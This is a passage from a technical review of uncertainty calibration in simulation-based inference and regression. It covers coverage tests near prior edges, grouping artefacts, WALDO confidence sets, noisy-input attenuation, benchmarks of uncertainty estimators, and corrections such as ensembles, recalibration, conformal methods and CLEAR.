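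Trimming a little from every parameter's range can also remove much of the prior. Payerne and colleagues kept 95% of each of six ranges in their test, which left 74% of the prior's volume. Nguyen and Murray's model has 44 parameters, and if they restricted all of them to the inner 90% at once, about 1% of the volume remained.

A trimmed test doesn't check the untrimmed posterior near the limits, and it removes any leaked probability before measuring coverage. If the posterior for the real data reaches the excluded zone, the analysis should use the trimmed posterior as well. Payerne and colleagues recommend either this or training on a broader prior from the start.

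A simple check for the excluded zone is to compare the prior with the posterior averaged over simulations from the full prior. If the posteriors are correct, both assign the same probability to any region. For example, if the lowest 5% of a range contains 5% of the true values, the posteriors should put an average of 5% of their probability there. A much smaller average means the estimator is losing probability at that edge.

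## Telling a real edge failure from an effect of grouping

Correct intervals can seem to fail at the edges of the range if we group the test cases by their true values, which nobody knows when making a prediction. The intervals then contain the truth too often in the middle of the range and too rarely at the extremes. A real edge failure looks much the same, so it helps to know what pattern grouping alone would produce.

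### A correct posterior that seems to fail

Suppose the truth θ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the observation is *x* = θ + *e*, where the noise *e* has the same distribution. The posterior is normal with mean *x*/2 and variance 1/2, so the exact 90% interval is *x*/2 ± 1.163. For any value of *x*, this interval contains the truth in 90% of the cases with that observation.

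Now fix the truth instead. The interval contains θ when *x*/2 is within 1.163 of it. Replacing *x* with θ + *e* turns this condition into |*e* − θ| < 2.326, so

coverage given θ = Φ(θ + 2.326) − Φ(θ − 2.326).

| Truth | Average centre of the interval | Noise for which the interval contains the truth | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.33 to 2.33 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.33 to 3.33 | 91% |
| 2 | 1 | −0.33 to 4.33 | 63% |
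| 3 | 1.5 | 0.67 to 5.33 | 25% |

The centre is half the observation because truths near zero are more common than large ones. An observation of 3 usually comes from a smaller truth plus positive noise, so halving it is right on average across the cases with that observation. But when the truth is 3, the observation is equally likely to be too high or too low, and half of it is almost always too low. Coverage averages exactly 90% over all truths, but it is above 90% for truths within 1.04 of zero, which are 70% of the total, and below 90% for the rest.

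Standardised errors mislead in the same way. Among cases with a true value of 2, they average 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the intervals look badly biased and too wide. Among cases with the same observation, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, as they should be. The common plot of predictions against true values has the same problem. Regressing the prediction on the truth gives a slope of 0.5 here, which looks like a failure at both ends, but regressing the truth on the prediction gives a slope of 1.

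To find out what grouping alone would produce, we draw a replacement truth for each simulated dataset from the model's own posterior, then sort by the replacements instead of the real truths. If the posterior is correct, both versions give the same coverage at each value, apart from sampling error. In this example, both give 25% at a truth of 3. If a model instead reported a posterior standard deviation of 0.5, its 90% intervals would contain replacement truths of 3 in 33% of cases but real ones in only 9%, which is a real failure. A posterior that ignores the data would show no gap, so this check can't replace a test that groups by observation.

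### Who needs which kind of coverage

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, write average coverage in two equivalent ways:

average coverage = average over θ of P(interval contains θ, given θ)

average coverage = average over *x* of P(interval contains θ, given *x*).

With the exact posterior, a 90% credible region has a 90% probability of containing the true θ given any observation *x*. Given a fixed θ, that probability varies from 98% down towards zero, and it only averages 90% across values of θ.

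Someone who acts on an observation needs coverage given *x*. A power company with three days of readings from a house doesn't know the true average use, so it needs to know how often the interval is right for houses with similar readings. A physicist measuring a constant of nature, however, may reasonably want an interval that works for every possible true value. The constant has one value, which nobody drew from a prior, and the prior in simulation-based inference is often just a convenient range of simulator settings.

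Low coverage at extreme truths is harmless if the truths come from the assumed prior, but it becomes a real failure when extreme truths are more common than the prior implies. In *Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models*, Carzon, Masserano and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer the energy and direction of gamma rays from the particle showers they cause in the atmosphere, using simulated rays from a source like the Crab Nebula. The network's 90% regions contained the truth for 86% of rays from that source, 81% from a second source and 73% from a hypothetical dark matter source. The dark matter source produces more very high-energy rays, which were rare in training.

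An interval can have the right coverage for every true value and still have the wrong coverage for a particular observation. The classical interval *x* ± 1.645 contains the truth 90% of the time for every θ. But if the truths follow the normal prior, it contains the truth in only 58% of cases where the observation is 3, so grouping by observation would make this valid interval look bad.

*Coverage is not enough* tests at a single true value, using 1,000 simulated universes in which a parameter of the early universe is 0. It warns that even an exact posterior may not have nominal coverage at that value, but says an approximately normal posterior is enough to ensure it. The example above contradicts this, because its posterior is exactly normal and its coverage at 3 is 25%. To ensure nominal coverage, the prior also has to be nearly flat over the plausible values.

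But the test did find a real problem. The neural method's 68% intervals contained the true value in only 58% to 62% of simulations, depending on how the data were summarized, while a conventional method's intervals contained it in 70% to 73%. Grouping can't explain the shortfall, because the true value was in the middle of the prior's range, where grouping simulations by their true value raises coverage.

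### Intervals that work for every truth

Jerzy Neyman described the standard way to build such intervals in 1937. For each candidate value of the parameter, the analyst chooses a set of unsurprising observations that would together occur 90% of the time if that value were true. The confidence set for an actual observation consists of every candidate value for which that observation is unsurprising. It includes the true value 90% of the time, whatever that value is.

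Doing this by brute force requires many simulations at each candidate value. *Likelihood-Free Frequentist Inference* (2021) provides a cheaper framework that learns from simulations spread over all the candidates. Masserano, Dorigo and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-Based Inference with WALDO*, adapt it to models that predict parameters or estimate posteriors:

1. Train the model on simulated data and get its posterior mean and variance for any observation.
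2. Simulate new data with parameters spread over the whole range. For each case, compute (posterior mean − θ)² / posterior variance, where θ is the true value.
3. Train a regression model to predict the 90th percentile of this quantity from θ. This is the critical value.
4. For a real observation, compute the same quantity for every candidate θ on a grid, and keep the candidates for which it does not exceed the critical value.
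5. Check the result on a third set of simulations by training a classifier to predict, from the true parameter, whether the set contains it.

In the example with normal noise, we can work out the exact critical values. WALDO keeps a candidate of 0 only if *x*/2 is within 0.82 of it, but keeps a candidate of 3 if *x*/2 is within 2.14. The table compares the resulting 90% sets with the other two intervals:

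| | Posterior interval | *x* ± 1.645 | WALDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width when the observation is 0 | 2.33 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Width when the observation is 3 | 2.33 | 3.29 | 3.72 |
| Average width | 2.33 | 3.29 | 2.81 |
| Coverage when the truth is 0 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Coverage when the truth is 3 | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| Coverage when the observation is 0 | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| Coverage when the observation is 3 | 90% | 58% | 91% |

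WALDO's sets are 21% wider than the posterior intervals on average, and most of the extra width is at extreme observations. No method that is valid at every truth can give smaller sets on average in this example. Carzon and colleagues prove that if the prior matches the real distribution of truths, a similar construction based on the posterior density has the smallest average size of any such method, and here the two constructions give identical sets.

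Valid sets can be narrower than the intervals they replace. Masserano and colleagues used almost 900,000 simulated particles to infer the energy of muons from their traces in a detector. Intervals of one standard deviation around a neural network's prediction contained the true value too often at some energies and too rarely at others. WALDO's sets had the right coverage at all energies and were shorter on average, presumably because some of the original intervals were wider than necessary.

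Wider sets can also change a scientific conclusion. Crisostomi, Dey and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Posterior Estimation with guaranteed exact coverage*, studied the vibrations of the black hole formed in the first merger that gravitational-wave detectors observed. Physicists disagree about whether the signal contains a faint second vibration. The network's original 95% region excluded zero amplitude for the second vibration, but the region calibrated at each parameter value included zero. The calibration took five million simulated inferences, each lasting less than a second, even though Crisostomi and colleagues varied only two parameters at a time. They fixed the others at their most probable values, so the coverage is exact only when those parameters have those values. *RECAP* warns that the critical values can be difficult to learn accurately when there are many parameters.

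*CP4SBI* (2025) instead divides the possible observations into groups with a regression tree, then uses conformal prediction to set the size of the posterior regions separately for each group. This suits people who have to make decisions based on an observation.

### Noisy inputs

Regression models show the same pattern when their inputs contain measurement error. Astronomers often find that predictions are too low for high true values and too high for low ones. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, traces this to the inputs. Suppose the outcome is β times the true input, the true inputs have standard deviation σ_range, and the recorded inputs add independent noise with standard deviation σₓ. Least squares divides the covariance of recorded input and outcome by the variance of the recorded input, so the learned slope is on average

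βσ²_range / (σ²_range + σ²ₓ) = β / (1 + (σₓ/σ_range)²).

The noise leaves the covariance unchanged but increases the variance, which makes the slope too shallow. The attenuation factor, which multiplies β, is 0.99 when the noise-to-range ratio is 0.1, 0.90 when it is 0.33 and 0.50 when it is 1.

More data don't help, because the sample size doesn't appear in the formula, and a larger sample only estimates the shallow slope more precisely. Measuring outcomes more accurately doesn't help either, because noise in them averages out. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2025), a neural network with over 4,000 parameters followed the same curve as a straight-line fit. Many inputs that respond to the same underlying quantity do reduce the problem, because their separate errors partly cancel.

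Ting's correction, LatentNN, treats the true inputs as unknowns and learns them together with the network *f*. It minimises

Σ (*y* − *f*(*x*_latent))² / σ²_y + Σ (*x*_recorded − *x*_latent)² / σ²ₓ,

where σ_y is the standard deviation of the noise in the outcomes. The second sum keeps each estimated input close to its recorded value, while the first lets it move to fit the outcome better. Ting measures success by the slope of predictions against true values. With one input and a noise-to-range ratio of 1, LatentNN raised this slope from about 0.5 to about 1. With three correlated inputs, it raised the slope only from 0.2 to 0.7. Ting considers the method reliable when the ratio is below about a half. It also requires knowing both noise levels, and understating the input noise leaves part of the attenuation in place.

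However, a slope below 1 against the truth isn't necessarily an error. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, show that least-squares predictions can be unbiased given the inputs and still shrink towards the mean given the outcome. The slope of the predictions against the outcome equals R², the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain. When the ratio is 1 and β is 1, the learned prediction is half the recorded input, just as the posterior mean is in the example with normal noise. Ting's derivation of the prediction bias averages over the noise at a fixed true input, so it groups cases by the truth.

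If new inputs are as noisy as the training inputs, removing the shrinkage makes predictions worse. Ting's one-input test used the line *y* = 2*x* with true inputs spread evenly from −5 to 5. When the input noise has the same variance as the true inputs (a ratio of 1), the shrunken predictions have a typical error of 4.1, compared with 5.8 for predictions from the true line.

One of Ting's astronomical examples shows how both views can be right. A network is trained on stars whose metallicity (their content of heavy elements, on a logarithmic scale) centres on −1. With a slope of 0.5, it predicts about −1.5 for a star at −2. Anyone studying known stars at −2 will see a large bias. But the stars predicted to be at −1.5 have a true average of about −1.5, provided they come from the same population as the training stars.

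The correction is useful when the goal is the true relationship, when future inputs will be cleaner, or when predictions serve as outcomes in another analysis. Suppose an aid programme raises household wealth by 1 unit, and researchers measure wealth with predictions from satellite images. If the predictions have a slope of 0.5 against true wealth, comparing them for treated and untreated households would show an effect of only about 0.5. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) describes this problem and notes that a highly accurate model can still understate such effects. *Shrink Responsibly* (2026) gives the same result when economists use shrunken estimates as outcomes. If all the estimates are equally precise, the later regression understates its slopes by exactly the shrinkage factor.

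### Intervals that are right on average across a curve

A smoothing spline fits a curve by balancing closeness to the data against roughness. In 1983, Grace Wahba derived intervals for these curves from a Gaussian process prior and tested them on fixed functions. Roughly 95% of the 95% intervals along a curve contained the true function. In 1988, Douglas Nychka explained why this works even when the true function is fixed rather than drawn from the prior. The variance used to compute the intervals is close to the average, over the curve, of the fit's random variance plus its squared bias. Coverage is therefore about right when averaged over the whole curve, but not at each point.

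For example, suppose the estimate has a random variance of 0.8 everywhere and no bias over 95% of the range. In the other 5%, the function has a sharp peak, which the spline flattens by 2 units. The squared bias averages 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, so the total variance is 1 and the 90% intervals extend 1.645 on either side of the estimate. They contain the true function 93% of the time away from the peak and 35% of the time at the peak, which averages to 90% across the curve.

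Whether the low coverage at the peak is a failure depends on what varies between runs. If every run uses this function, the peak is always in the same place, and the intervals there are wrong for anyone predicting that function. If each run draws a new function from the prior, the peaks occur in different places, and selecting the inputs where each true function peaks would again be sorting by the truth.

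### Choosing the grouping variable

Testers should decide beforehand who will use the intervals, and group cases by something those users will know when they use them. If a posterior is correct for every observation, it is also correct on average over any set of observations. It is therefore safe to group cases by anything computed from the data alone, such as the inputs, the prediction or the width of the interval. The edge bands and distances to training points in the previous section meet this condition. A test of a posterior estimator near a limit of its prior should group cases by how close the posterior mean is to the limit, not by how close the true parameter is.

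Grouping by the true value is right only when testing a claim that the intervals work at every true value. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) accordingly switches from posterior regions to confidence sets when it describes coverage plots at a fixed parameter value.

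## What the tests show about common methods, and which corrections help

In August 2026, Wizgall and colleagues compared 17 common regression methods on simulated tasks with known reference posteriors. The methods come from four families: Bayesian linear regression, Gaussian processes, ensembles of decision trees, and neural networks. The 312 tasks cover every combination of 13 sets of real inputs, three priors over functions, four noise patterns, and two arrangements of the training points, one of which leaves an outer region empty. They ran each task with ten random seeds.

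### Ranking inputs by uncertainty

For each task, Wizgall and colleagues ranked the evaluation points by the method's stated model uncertainty and again by the epistemic part of posterior risk. They then computed the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. The average ranged from 0.16 for the worst method to 0.69 for the best. For noise, the same comparison gave 0.42 to 0.86. These methods led or trailed:

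| Method | Source of its model uncertainty | Result for model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Variational latent Gaussian process | Posterior variance of a Gaussian process (a second one models the noise) | Among the best, also for noise |
| Spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process | Gaussian process layer on a network that keeps distant inputs apart | 0.65, among the best, also for noise |
| Deep kernel learning | Gaussian process layer on an ordinary network | 0.38 |
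| Evidential network | One network outputs it directly | Bottom two |
| Direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP) | A second network predicts the first one's squared error | Bottom two |

The benchmark favours Gaussian processes only slightly, even though they also generated a third of the tasks. Their average rank was 4.0 on those tasks and 4.6 on the rest. Tree methods gained more, as their average rank improved from 12.8 to 9.0 when the prior matched. The top three methods (the two in the table and an exact Gaussian process) and the bottom two were the same under all three priors.

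The gap between the second and third rows of the table arises because an ordinary network can map inputs from unrelated regions onto nearly the same internal features. No output layer can then separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Spectral normalization limits how much each layer can stretch its input, and in these tests it made networks better at preserving distances between inputs. Wizgall and colleagues added it to eight other neural methods. It raised the correlation by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four that compute their uncertainty from a single network's features, but had no effect on ensembles or dropout.

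Each ensemble of networks had only ten members, because every member must be trained separately. A variance estimated from ten values has a standard error of 47% (√(2/9)), and this scatter alone limits the rank correlation to about 0.7. Dropout can make 128 predictions from one trained network, which raises the limit to 0.97. A user who can train more members may therefore get better results from an ensemble than those in the benchmark.

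A noisy training signal probably hurts DEUP. Its second network learns from single squared errors, and in the electricity example the squared noise alone averages 16 with a standard deviation of 23. That much noise makes differences of a few units in model uncertainty hard to detect, especially since the second network trains on only a fifth of the data.

The evidential network has a more basic problem. It outputs a centre and three further numbers, ν, α and β, which give

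noise variance = β/(α − 1)

model variance = β/(ν(α − 1)).

Training scores the resulting predictive distribution against the outcomes, but different values of ν and β can produce exactly the same distribution. With α = 3, ν = 16/9 with β = 32 and ν = 24 with β = 48 give identical predictions, with a total variance of 25. Under the first pair, 16 of that variance is noise and 9 is model uncertainty, as in the electricity example. Under the second, the split is 24 and 1. Both splits fit the outcomes equally well, so the choice between them depends largely on extra penalties in the training loss. For a tree-based version of this method, the estimated noise and model uncertainty had a rank correlation of 1.00. The true noise and the posterior variance are also correlated in these tasks, but only at 0.42.

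Tabular foundation models fall outside the four families. These networks train on many simulated tables and then predict outcomes in a new table without retraining, so they approximate Bayesian inference under the prior that generated the training tables. Like a neural posterior estimator, they could have correct average coverage on data from that prior but poor coverage for a function that is unusual under that prior. Their predictive distribution also describes only total uncertainty, so testing their model uncertainty requires a separate estimate of it, such as the confidence intervals that Ye and colleagues obtained by training a network on known errors.

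### A correct ranking can come with the wrong width

Like the correlation in Klein's tests, rank correlation does not measure the size of the stated uncertainty. A method that reports half the correct standard deviation at every input scores a perfect 1, but its 90% confidence intervals contain the true function only 59% of the time. One of the 17 methods multiplies all its variances by a single factor fitted on held-out data, and Wizgall and colleagues point out that this factor cannot change any ranking.

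They chose rank correlation because the right scale depends on the loss function, which they don't give to the methods, and because many uses need only the order. That is reasonable for deciding which cases to send to an expert first, but it means the benchmark can't show whether any method's intervals, including the leaders', have the right coverage. Wizgall and colleagues tuned all the methods by the likelihood of held-out outcomes, which depends on the total uncertainty and doesn't reward dividing it correctly into its components. The leaders' confidence intervals therefore still need a coverage test, which could use the posterior draws stored for every task.

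### Spotting unfamiliar data is a different task

Wizgall and colleagues checked whether the common indirect test, which uses unfamiliar inputs, ranks the methods the same way as the direct comparison. They trained every method on white wines and used its model uncertainty to pick out red wines. The score is the probability that a random red wine gets a higher uncertainty than a random white one, so guessing scores 0.5.

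At first the two rankings largely agreed. Most red wines are far from the white ones in their chemical measurements, and a simple measure of distance from the training data scored 0.98, about the same as the best methods. After Wizgall and colleagues matched red and white wines by distance, ensembles of networks did best, with scores of 0.67 and 0.64, while the two leaders in the table above scored 0.53 and 0.55, close to guessing. The new ranking was almost unrelated to the direct one, although within the white wines the two leaders tracked the true model uncertainty far better than the ensembles.

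The theory in Paplhám and colleagues explains why this can happen. The best possible score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the density of unfamiliar inputs at *x* divided by the density of familiar ones. This ratio depends only on where the inputs lie, so replacing the function that generates the outcomes with a much harder one would change the model uncertainty but not the ratio. In their tests of 14 methods on data with repeated human labels, some methods ranked near the top on one task and near the bottom on another. Someone who needs to detect unfamiliar inputs should test for that, but the result is little help in judging the width of a confidence interval.

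### Errors that all the models share

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that common methods miss part of the model uncertainty by design. Ensembles, dropout and approximate Bayesian networks measure it by how much different versions of a model disagree. If all the versions make the same error, they agree with each other and the stated model uncertainty is small. The error then reappears as noise, because a network learns the noise level from the squared differences between outcomes and predictions. For a prediction *g*(*x*), these average

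σ²(*x*) + (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))².

In the electricity example, suppose an ensemble's estimates at −15 °C are 3 kWh too low on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kWh. The ensemble reports this standard deviation correctly, but its estimate of the noise variance rises from 16 to 25. The 90% prediction interval extends 8.4 kWh on either side of the estimate and contains 90% of new outcomes, so a test on held-out data does not reveal the problem. But the 90% confidence interval extends only 1.6 kWh on either side and contains the true average in 9% of runs.

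Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this on simulated data with the function

*f*(*x*) = sin(1/(5(*x* + 0.16)³))

and a noise standard deviation of *x*². Between 0 and 0.4, the function goes through more than seven full oscillations and the noise is small. Above 0.4, the function is smooth and the noise is large. Only about 18% of the inputs fall in the difficult part. An ensemble of ten networks smoothed over the oscillations there. It reported substantial noise where there was almost none, and low model uncertainty where its predictions were clearly wrong.

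Their second argument is that ensembles also miss part of the scatter. Predictions vary with the random starting weights and with the training dataset, but an ensemble whose members share one dataset captures only the variation from the weights. To measure both, Jiménez and colleagues trained ten networks on each of 20 fresh datasets. The variance of all 200 predictions was higher than the ensemble's estimate of model uncertainty. Bootstrapping, which trains each member on a resampled dataset, should help, but in their experiments its estimate was still too low.

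The benchmark supports the first argument on many more functions. Every method's stated model uncertainty agreed better with posterior variance, which doesn't depend on the prediction, than with posterior risk, which includes the prediction's distance from the posterior mean. That distance isn't quite the same as the bias in the electricity example, because it comes from one training sample and includes random error. The benchmark measures agreement by rank correlation, which can't show that an estimate is too low, so the evidence about the size of the estimates comes from the retraining experiment.

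Jiménez and colleagues note that predicting the error directly can account for bias in principle, but DEUP, which uses this approach, finished in the bottom two. They recommend treating stated model uncertainty as a lower bound and checking for bias separately. With simulated data, one can check for bias by averaging the standardised error at each input.

### Overconfident posterior estimators

Hermans and colleagues ran the best-known coverage study of simulation-based inference in 2021. They tested methods on seven problems, including queues, epidemics, predator-prey populations and gravitational waves, and inferred up to three parameters in each. The methods included neural posterior estimators, classifiers that learn ratios of probabilities, sequential versions of both, and older methods that keep the parameters whose simulated data resemble the observation. Training used between 1,024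 and 131,072 simulations.

Every method produced overconfident posteriors on at least one problem. Overconfidence was most common with few simulations and with sequential methods, which are supposed to need fewer simulations because they concentrate on one observation. Hermans and colleagues suggest that an overly narrow early posterior can keep later rounds from simulating the parameters it wrongly excluded, which makes the error worse.

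Sequential methods also take much more computation to check. A network that works for any observation needs training only once, and Hermans and colleagues tested each one on at least 5,000 unseen simulations. For a sequential method, they had to repeat the whole procedure for every test observation, and they stopped at 300. Even so, an average evaluation took about 2,800 days of processor time, compared with 200 for the reusable networks. At 90% coverage, the standard error of the coverage estimate is 1.7 percentage points with 300 tests and 0.4 with 5,000.

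The 2026 results from *Coverage is not enough* and from Payerne and colleagues show that overconfidence has persisted since then. The tools have changed more, and there are now several local coverage tests and several ways to correct a network that fails them.

### More simulations and ensembles

The obvious correction, training on more simulations, often helps because a larger training set leaves less room for error in the learned posterior. But Hermans and colleagues found that even the largest numbers of simulations they tried didn't guarantee adequate coverage. In Tirapongprasert and Ho's tests, more simulations from the same range also did little for the drop near the edges, and padding the training range worked better. Simulations can also take too much computing time to run more of them. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* uses 2,000 simulated universes from a collection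 of 44,100 that took more than 35 million processor hours, or about 800 hours each.

An ensemble improves the estimated posterior without more simulations. It averages the posterior densities of several networks trained from different random starting weights, which is equivalent to pooling an equal number of draws from each. The variance of the averaged posterior is the average variance of the members plus the variance of their centres. Averaging also brings the centre closer to the correct one, because independent errors partly cancel.

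To see both effects, suppose the correct posterior has a standard deviation of 2 kWh. Each network's posterior has this width, but its centre is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 kWh.

| Estimator | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| One network | 81% |
| Five networks with independent errors | 94% |
| Five networks that share half of the error variance | 88% |

If the members' errors are independent, the ensemble's uncertainty estimate is slightly too large. But members trained on the same simulations will share some of their error. Averaging their predictions doesn't cancel the shared part, and the spread between them doesn't include it.

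This fits what Hermans and colleagues observed. Ensembles of five networks consistently had higher coverage than the average single network, but some were still overconfident. Coverage rose further with more members. Resampling the training simulations for each member was less reliable, perhaps because each network then sees fewer distinct simulations. An ensemble seems a sensible default when training the posterior estimator takes little compute compared with running the simulations, but it can still be overconfident.

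### Rescaling and recalibrating

If a trained model is overconfident, one can leave it as it is and correct its output. The simplest correction multiplies every stated variance by

average squared error on held-out cases / average stated variance.

Multiplying the noise and the model uncertainty by the same number makes the average variance right, but a model that assigned too much of the total to noise still does so afterwards.

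Recalibrating quantiles is more flexible because it can change the shape of the distribution as well as its width:

1. Simulate new cases and compute the PIT value of each true value.
2. For a desired level *p*, find the number *q* that a fraction *p* of the PIT values fall below.
3. Report the model's quantile at level *q* as the corrected quantile at level *p*.

If a model's standard deviation is half the correct one, the correct 5% quantile is the model's 0.05% quantile. With only 1,000 posterior draws, at most about one would fall below that point, so estimating it for a badly overconfident model requires many more draws or a formula for the distribution.

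Hermans and colleagues suggest the same idea for posterior regions. For example, if the spread of a normal posterior is 23% too small, its 90% regions contain the truth 79% of the time and its 97% regions contain it about 90% of the time, so one would report the 97% region as the 90% region.

With several parameters, or a skewed distribution, the scale of measurement also matters. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* gives an example in which the 95% highest-density region for a parameter θ runs from −1.95 to 1.95. The 95% region for exp(θ) runs from 0.03 to 5.23, which is −3.5 to 1.65 on the scale of θ. The two regions contain different parameter values, so a level that gives the right coverage on one scale may not on the other.

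All these corrections apply the same rule at every input, and this is why they can repair the average and leave the edges wrong. Take a model whose prediction intervals have the right centres but are too narrow, especially in the edge bands:

| | Interior (90% of inputs) | Edge bands (10%) | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of standardised errors | 1.2 | 2.5 | |
| Coverage of the stated 90% intervals | 83% | 49% | 80% |
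| Coverage after widening all intervals by 33% | 93% | 62% | 90% |
| Coverage with a separate factor for each region | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Widening all the intervals by a single factor of 1.33 gives perfect average coverage. But the intervals are then wider than necessary in the interior and miss 38% of outcomes at the edge. These errors offset each other in the average, so someone who checks only that would conclude that the model is calibrated.

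A separate factor for each region works if the regions are chosen well and contain enough cases. A real calibration set of 1,000 points would have only about 100 in the edge bands, so coverage there would be uncertain by about 3 percentage points. A simulation can supply more points. If the errors come from smoothing bias at the edge, changing the model is better than widening its intervals.

### Conformal adjustment

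Conformal prediction turns rescaling into a procedure that guarantees average coverage for exchangeable data. A common version starts from predicted 5% and 95% quantiles. It finds the smallest γ that, added at both ends, makes the intervals contain the required number of held-out outcomes, and then adds the same γ to both ends of every new interval. Because γ doesn't vary with the input, the problem in the table remains. The guarantee also doesn't apply to inputs beyond the range of the held-out data, because they aren't exchangeable with it.

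For posterior estimators, *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* describes a 2023 method by Patel and colleagues:

1. Simulate calibration cases from the prior and compute the estimated posterior density at each true value.
2. Find the cut-off that leaves about 90% of these densities above it (with a small correction for the number of cases).
3. For a new observation, keep all parameter values whose density is above the cut-off.

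According to the thesis, this is the only method in its survey with a guarantee for a finite number of calibration cases. But using one cut-off for all observations can produce regions with the wrong coverage even when the posterior is correct. Suppose half of the observations have a normal posterior with standard deviation 1, the other half have one with standard deviation 3, and the network gets both exactly right. The broad posterior has a lower density near its centre, so the cut-off removes more of it. The regions contain the truth 96% of the time for the first group and 84% for the second.

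Comparing probability levels instead of densities avoids this. For each calibration case, one records the probability level of the smallest highest-density region that contains the true value. The 90th percentile of these levels then sets the level for the corrected 90% regions. If the posterior is already correct, its 90% regions stay the same except for sampling error. This is the recalibration of levels from the previous section with a conformal guarantee added.

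### Penalties and cautious priors in training

Overconfidence can also be discouraged during training. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* describes a method that estimates coverage on each batch of simulations and adds a penalty to the loss, either for any deviation from the nominal level or for overconfidence alone. Estimating coverage on every batch slows training. A penalty can't replace the ordinary loss, since a network that Remy and colleagues trained only on coverage predicted distributions that were biased and too wide.

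A cheaper penalty, called balancing, was first used for classifiers in simulation-based inference. Such a classifier receives a pair of parameters and data, and outputs the probability *d* that they belong together, as opposed to being drawn separately. If both kinds of pair are equally common, the best classifier is

*d* = *p*(θ, *x*) / (*p*(θ, *x*) + *p*(θ)*p*(*x*)).

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and integrating shows that the average of *d* over matching pairs plus its average over separate pairs equals 1. Balancing penalizes departures from this condition. The correct classifier incurs no penalty, but neither does one that always outputs 0.5, which corresponds to returning the prior. In the thesis's experiments, balanced methods were usually close to calibrated or too cautious. When they are too cautious, the added width may hide information that the data contain.

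The thesis also tests Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of a network's weights. It sets the prior on the weights so that the untrained network returns, on average, the prior on the simulator's parameters. The method therefore starts out uninformative but calibrated, and its posteriors become narrower with more simulations. With only about ten simulations, its posteriors were cautious or only slightly overconfident, while those of ordinary networks were clearly overconfident. But it could need several orders of magnitude more simulations than ordinary networks to reach the same accuracy.

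Reducing the weight of the prior to 1% recovered much of the accuracy but brought back some of the overconfidence. In a cosmological problem with up to 1,800 training simulations, a single network was overconfident when it had few simulations, and the Bayesian version with this reduced weight was cautious and more accurate. Only 200 simulations remained for testing, so a measured coverage near 90% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

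### Scaling the two uncertainties separately

For regression, Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, address the edge problem by giving noise and model uncertainty a scale factor each. Their interval extends from the prediction by

γ₁ × noise width + γ₂ × model width.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an ensemble on resampled data. Its median is the prediction, and the spread of its members gives the model width.
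2. Train quantile regressions on the differences between outcomes and predictions. These give the noise width.
3. For each of more than 4,000 values of the ratio γ₂/γ₁, find the smallest γ₁ that gives the intervals the required coverage on held-out data.
4. Choose the ratio with the lowest quantile loss, which penalizes both wide intervals and missed outcomes.

The electricity example shows why two factors can work when one doesn't. The noise has a standard deviation of 4 kWh everywhere, and the model's standard deviation grows from 1 kWh in the interior to 6 in a sparse region and 20 far outside the data. Both stated uncertainties are correct, but the method has to learn how to combine them. A single factor will mostly fit the interior, because nearly all the held-out cases are there. Two factors can fit both the interior and the sparse region if enough cases come from each.

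| 90% prediction interval based on | Coverage in the interior | Coverage in the sparse region | Coverage far outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise width only | 90% | 65% | 26% |
| Model width only | 90% | almost 100% (3.4 times too wide) | almost 100% (4 times too wide) |
| Both, with separate factors | 90% | 90% | 80% |

The last entry is below 90% because independent standard deviations combine through their squares, so a weighted sum of widths can match the correct total only at some points. Azizi and colleagues acknowledge that adding the widths is one possible choice of structure.

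Their simulations show the same pattern. They drew inputs from a normal distribution so that only about nine of the 3,500 training points would be more than three standard deviations from the centre. They averaged results over 100 datasets. With constant noise, intervals based on noise alone covered well near the centre but too little in the tails. Intervals based on the ensemble alone covered slightly too little near the centre and became far too wide in the tails. With both factors, coverage stayed close to the 90% target across the range.

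Azizi and colleagues also compared methods on 17 real datasets. Coverage at each input is unknown for these, so they measured average width and quantile loss at the 95% level. Intervals from the ensemble alone were 17.5% wider than CLEAR's, and those from ordinary quantile regression were 28.3% wider. But CLEAR's noise component, quantile regression on the prediction errors, gave intervals only 3% wider when used alone, with a 9.4% higher loss. Much of CLEAR's advantage over ordinary quantile regression therefore comes from step 2, and the second factor matters mainly where data are sparse.

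The factors can also be hard to estimate. In a test on house prices with only 20% of the training data, the chosen ratio was 100, the largest value in the grid, so the best value may have been higher. Azizi and colleagues warn of overfitting with small calibration sets, though all of theirs had at least 150 points. In their main experiments, they also use the same held-out data for steps 3 and 4, which weakens the conformal guarantee. They provide another version that splits the data between the two steps.

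CLEAR can't correct a shared bias. If all members of an ensemble smooth over the same oscillations, the model width there is near zero, and multiplying it by any reasonable factor leaves it small. CLEAR also fits its factors to held-out outcomes, so they calibrate the total uncertainty. Only a simulation with a known *f* can show whether γ₂ times the model width gives a valid confidence interval for the function.

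### Retesting with fresh simulations

A correction has to pass a test on new simulations that were not used to fit it. If we choose a factor so that 90% of calibration cases fall inside their intervals, those cases will show 90% coverage whether or not the correction works on new ones. Picking the best of several corrections causes a less obvious version of this problem. Suppose ten corrected models all have a true coverage of 87%, and we test each on its own set of 400 simulations. The highest of the ten results will be 89.6% on average, so the model we pick will look almost perfectly calibrated.

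A sound retest follows this order:

1. Fix the model, the correction and all their settings.
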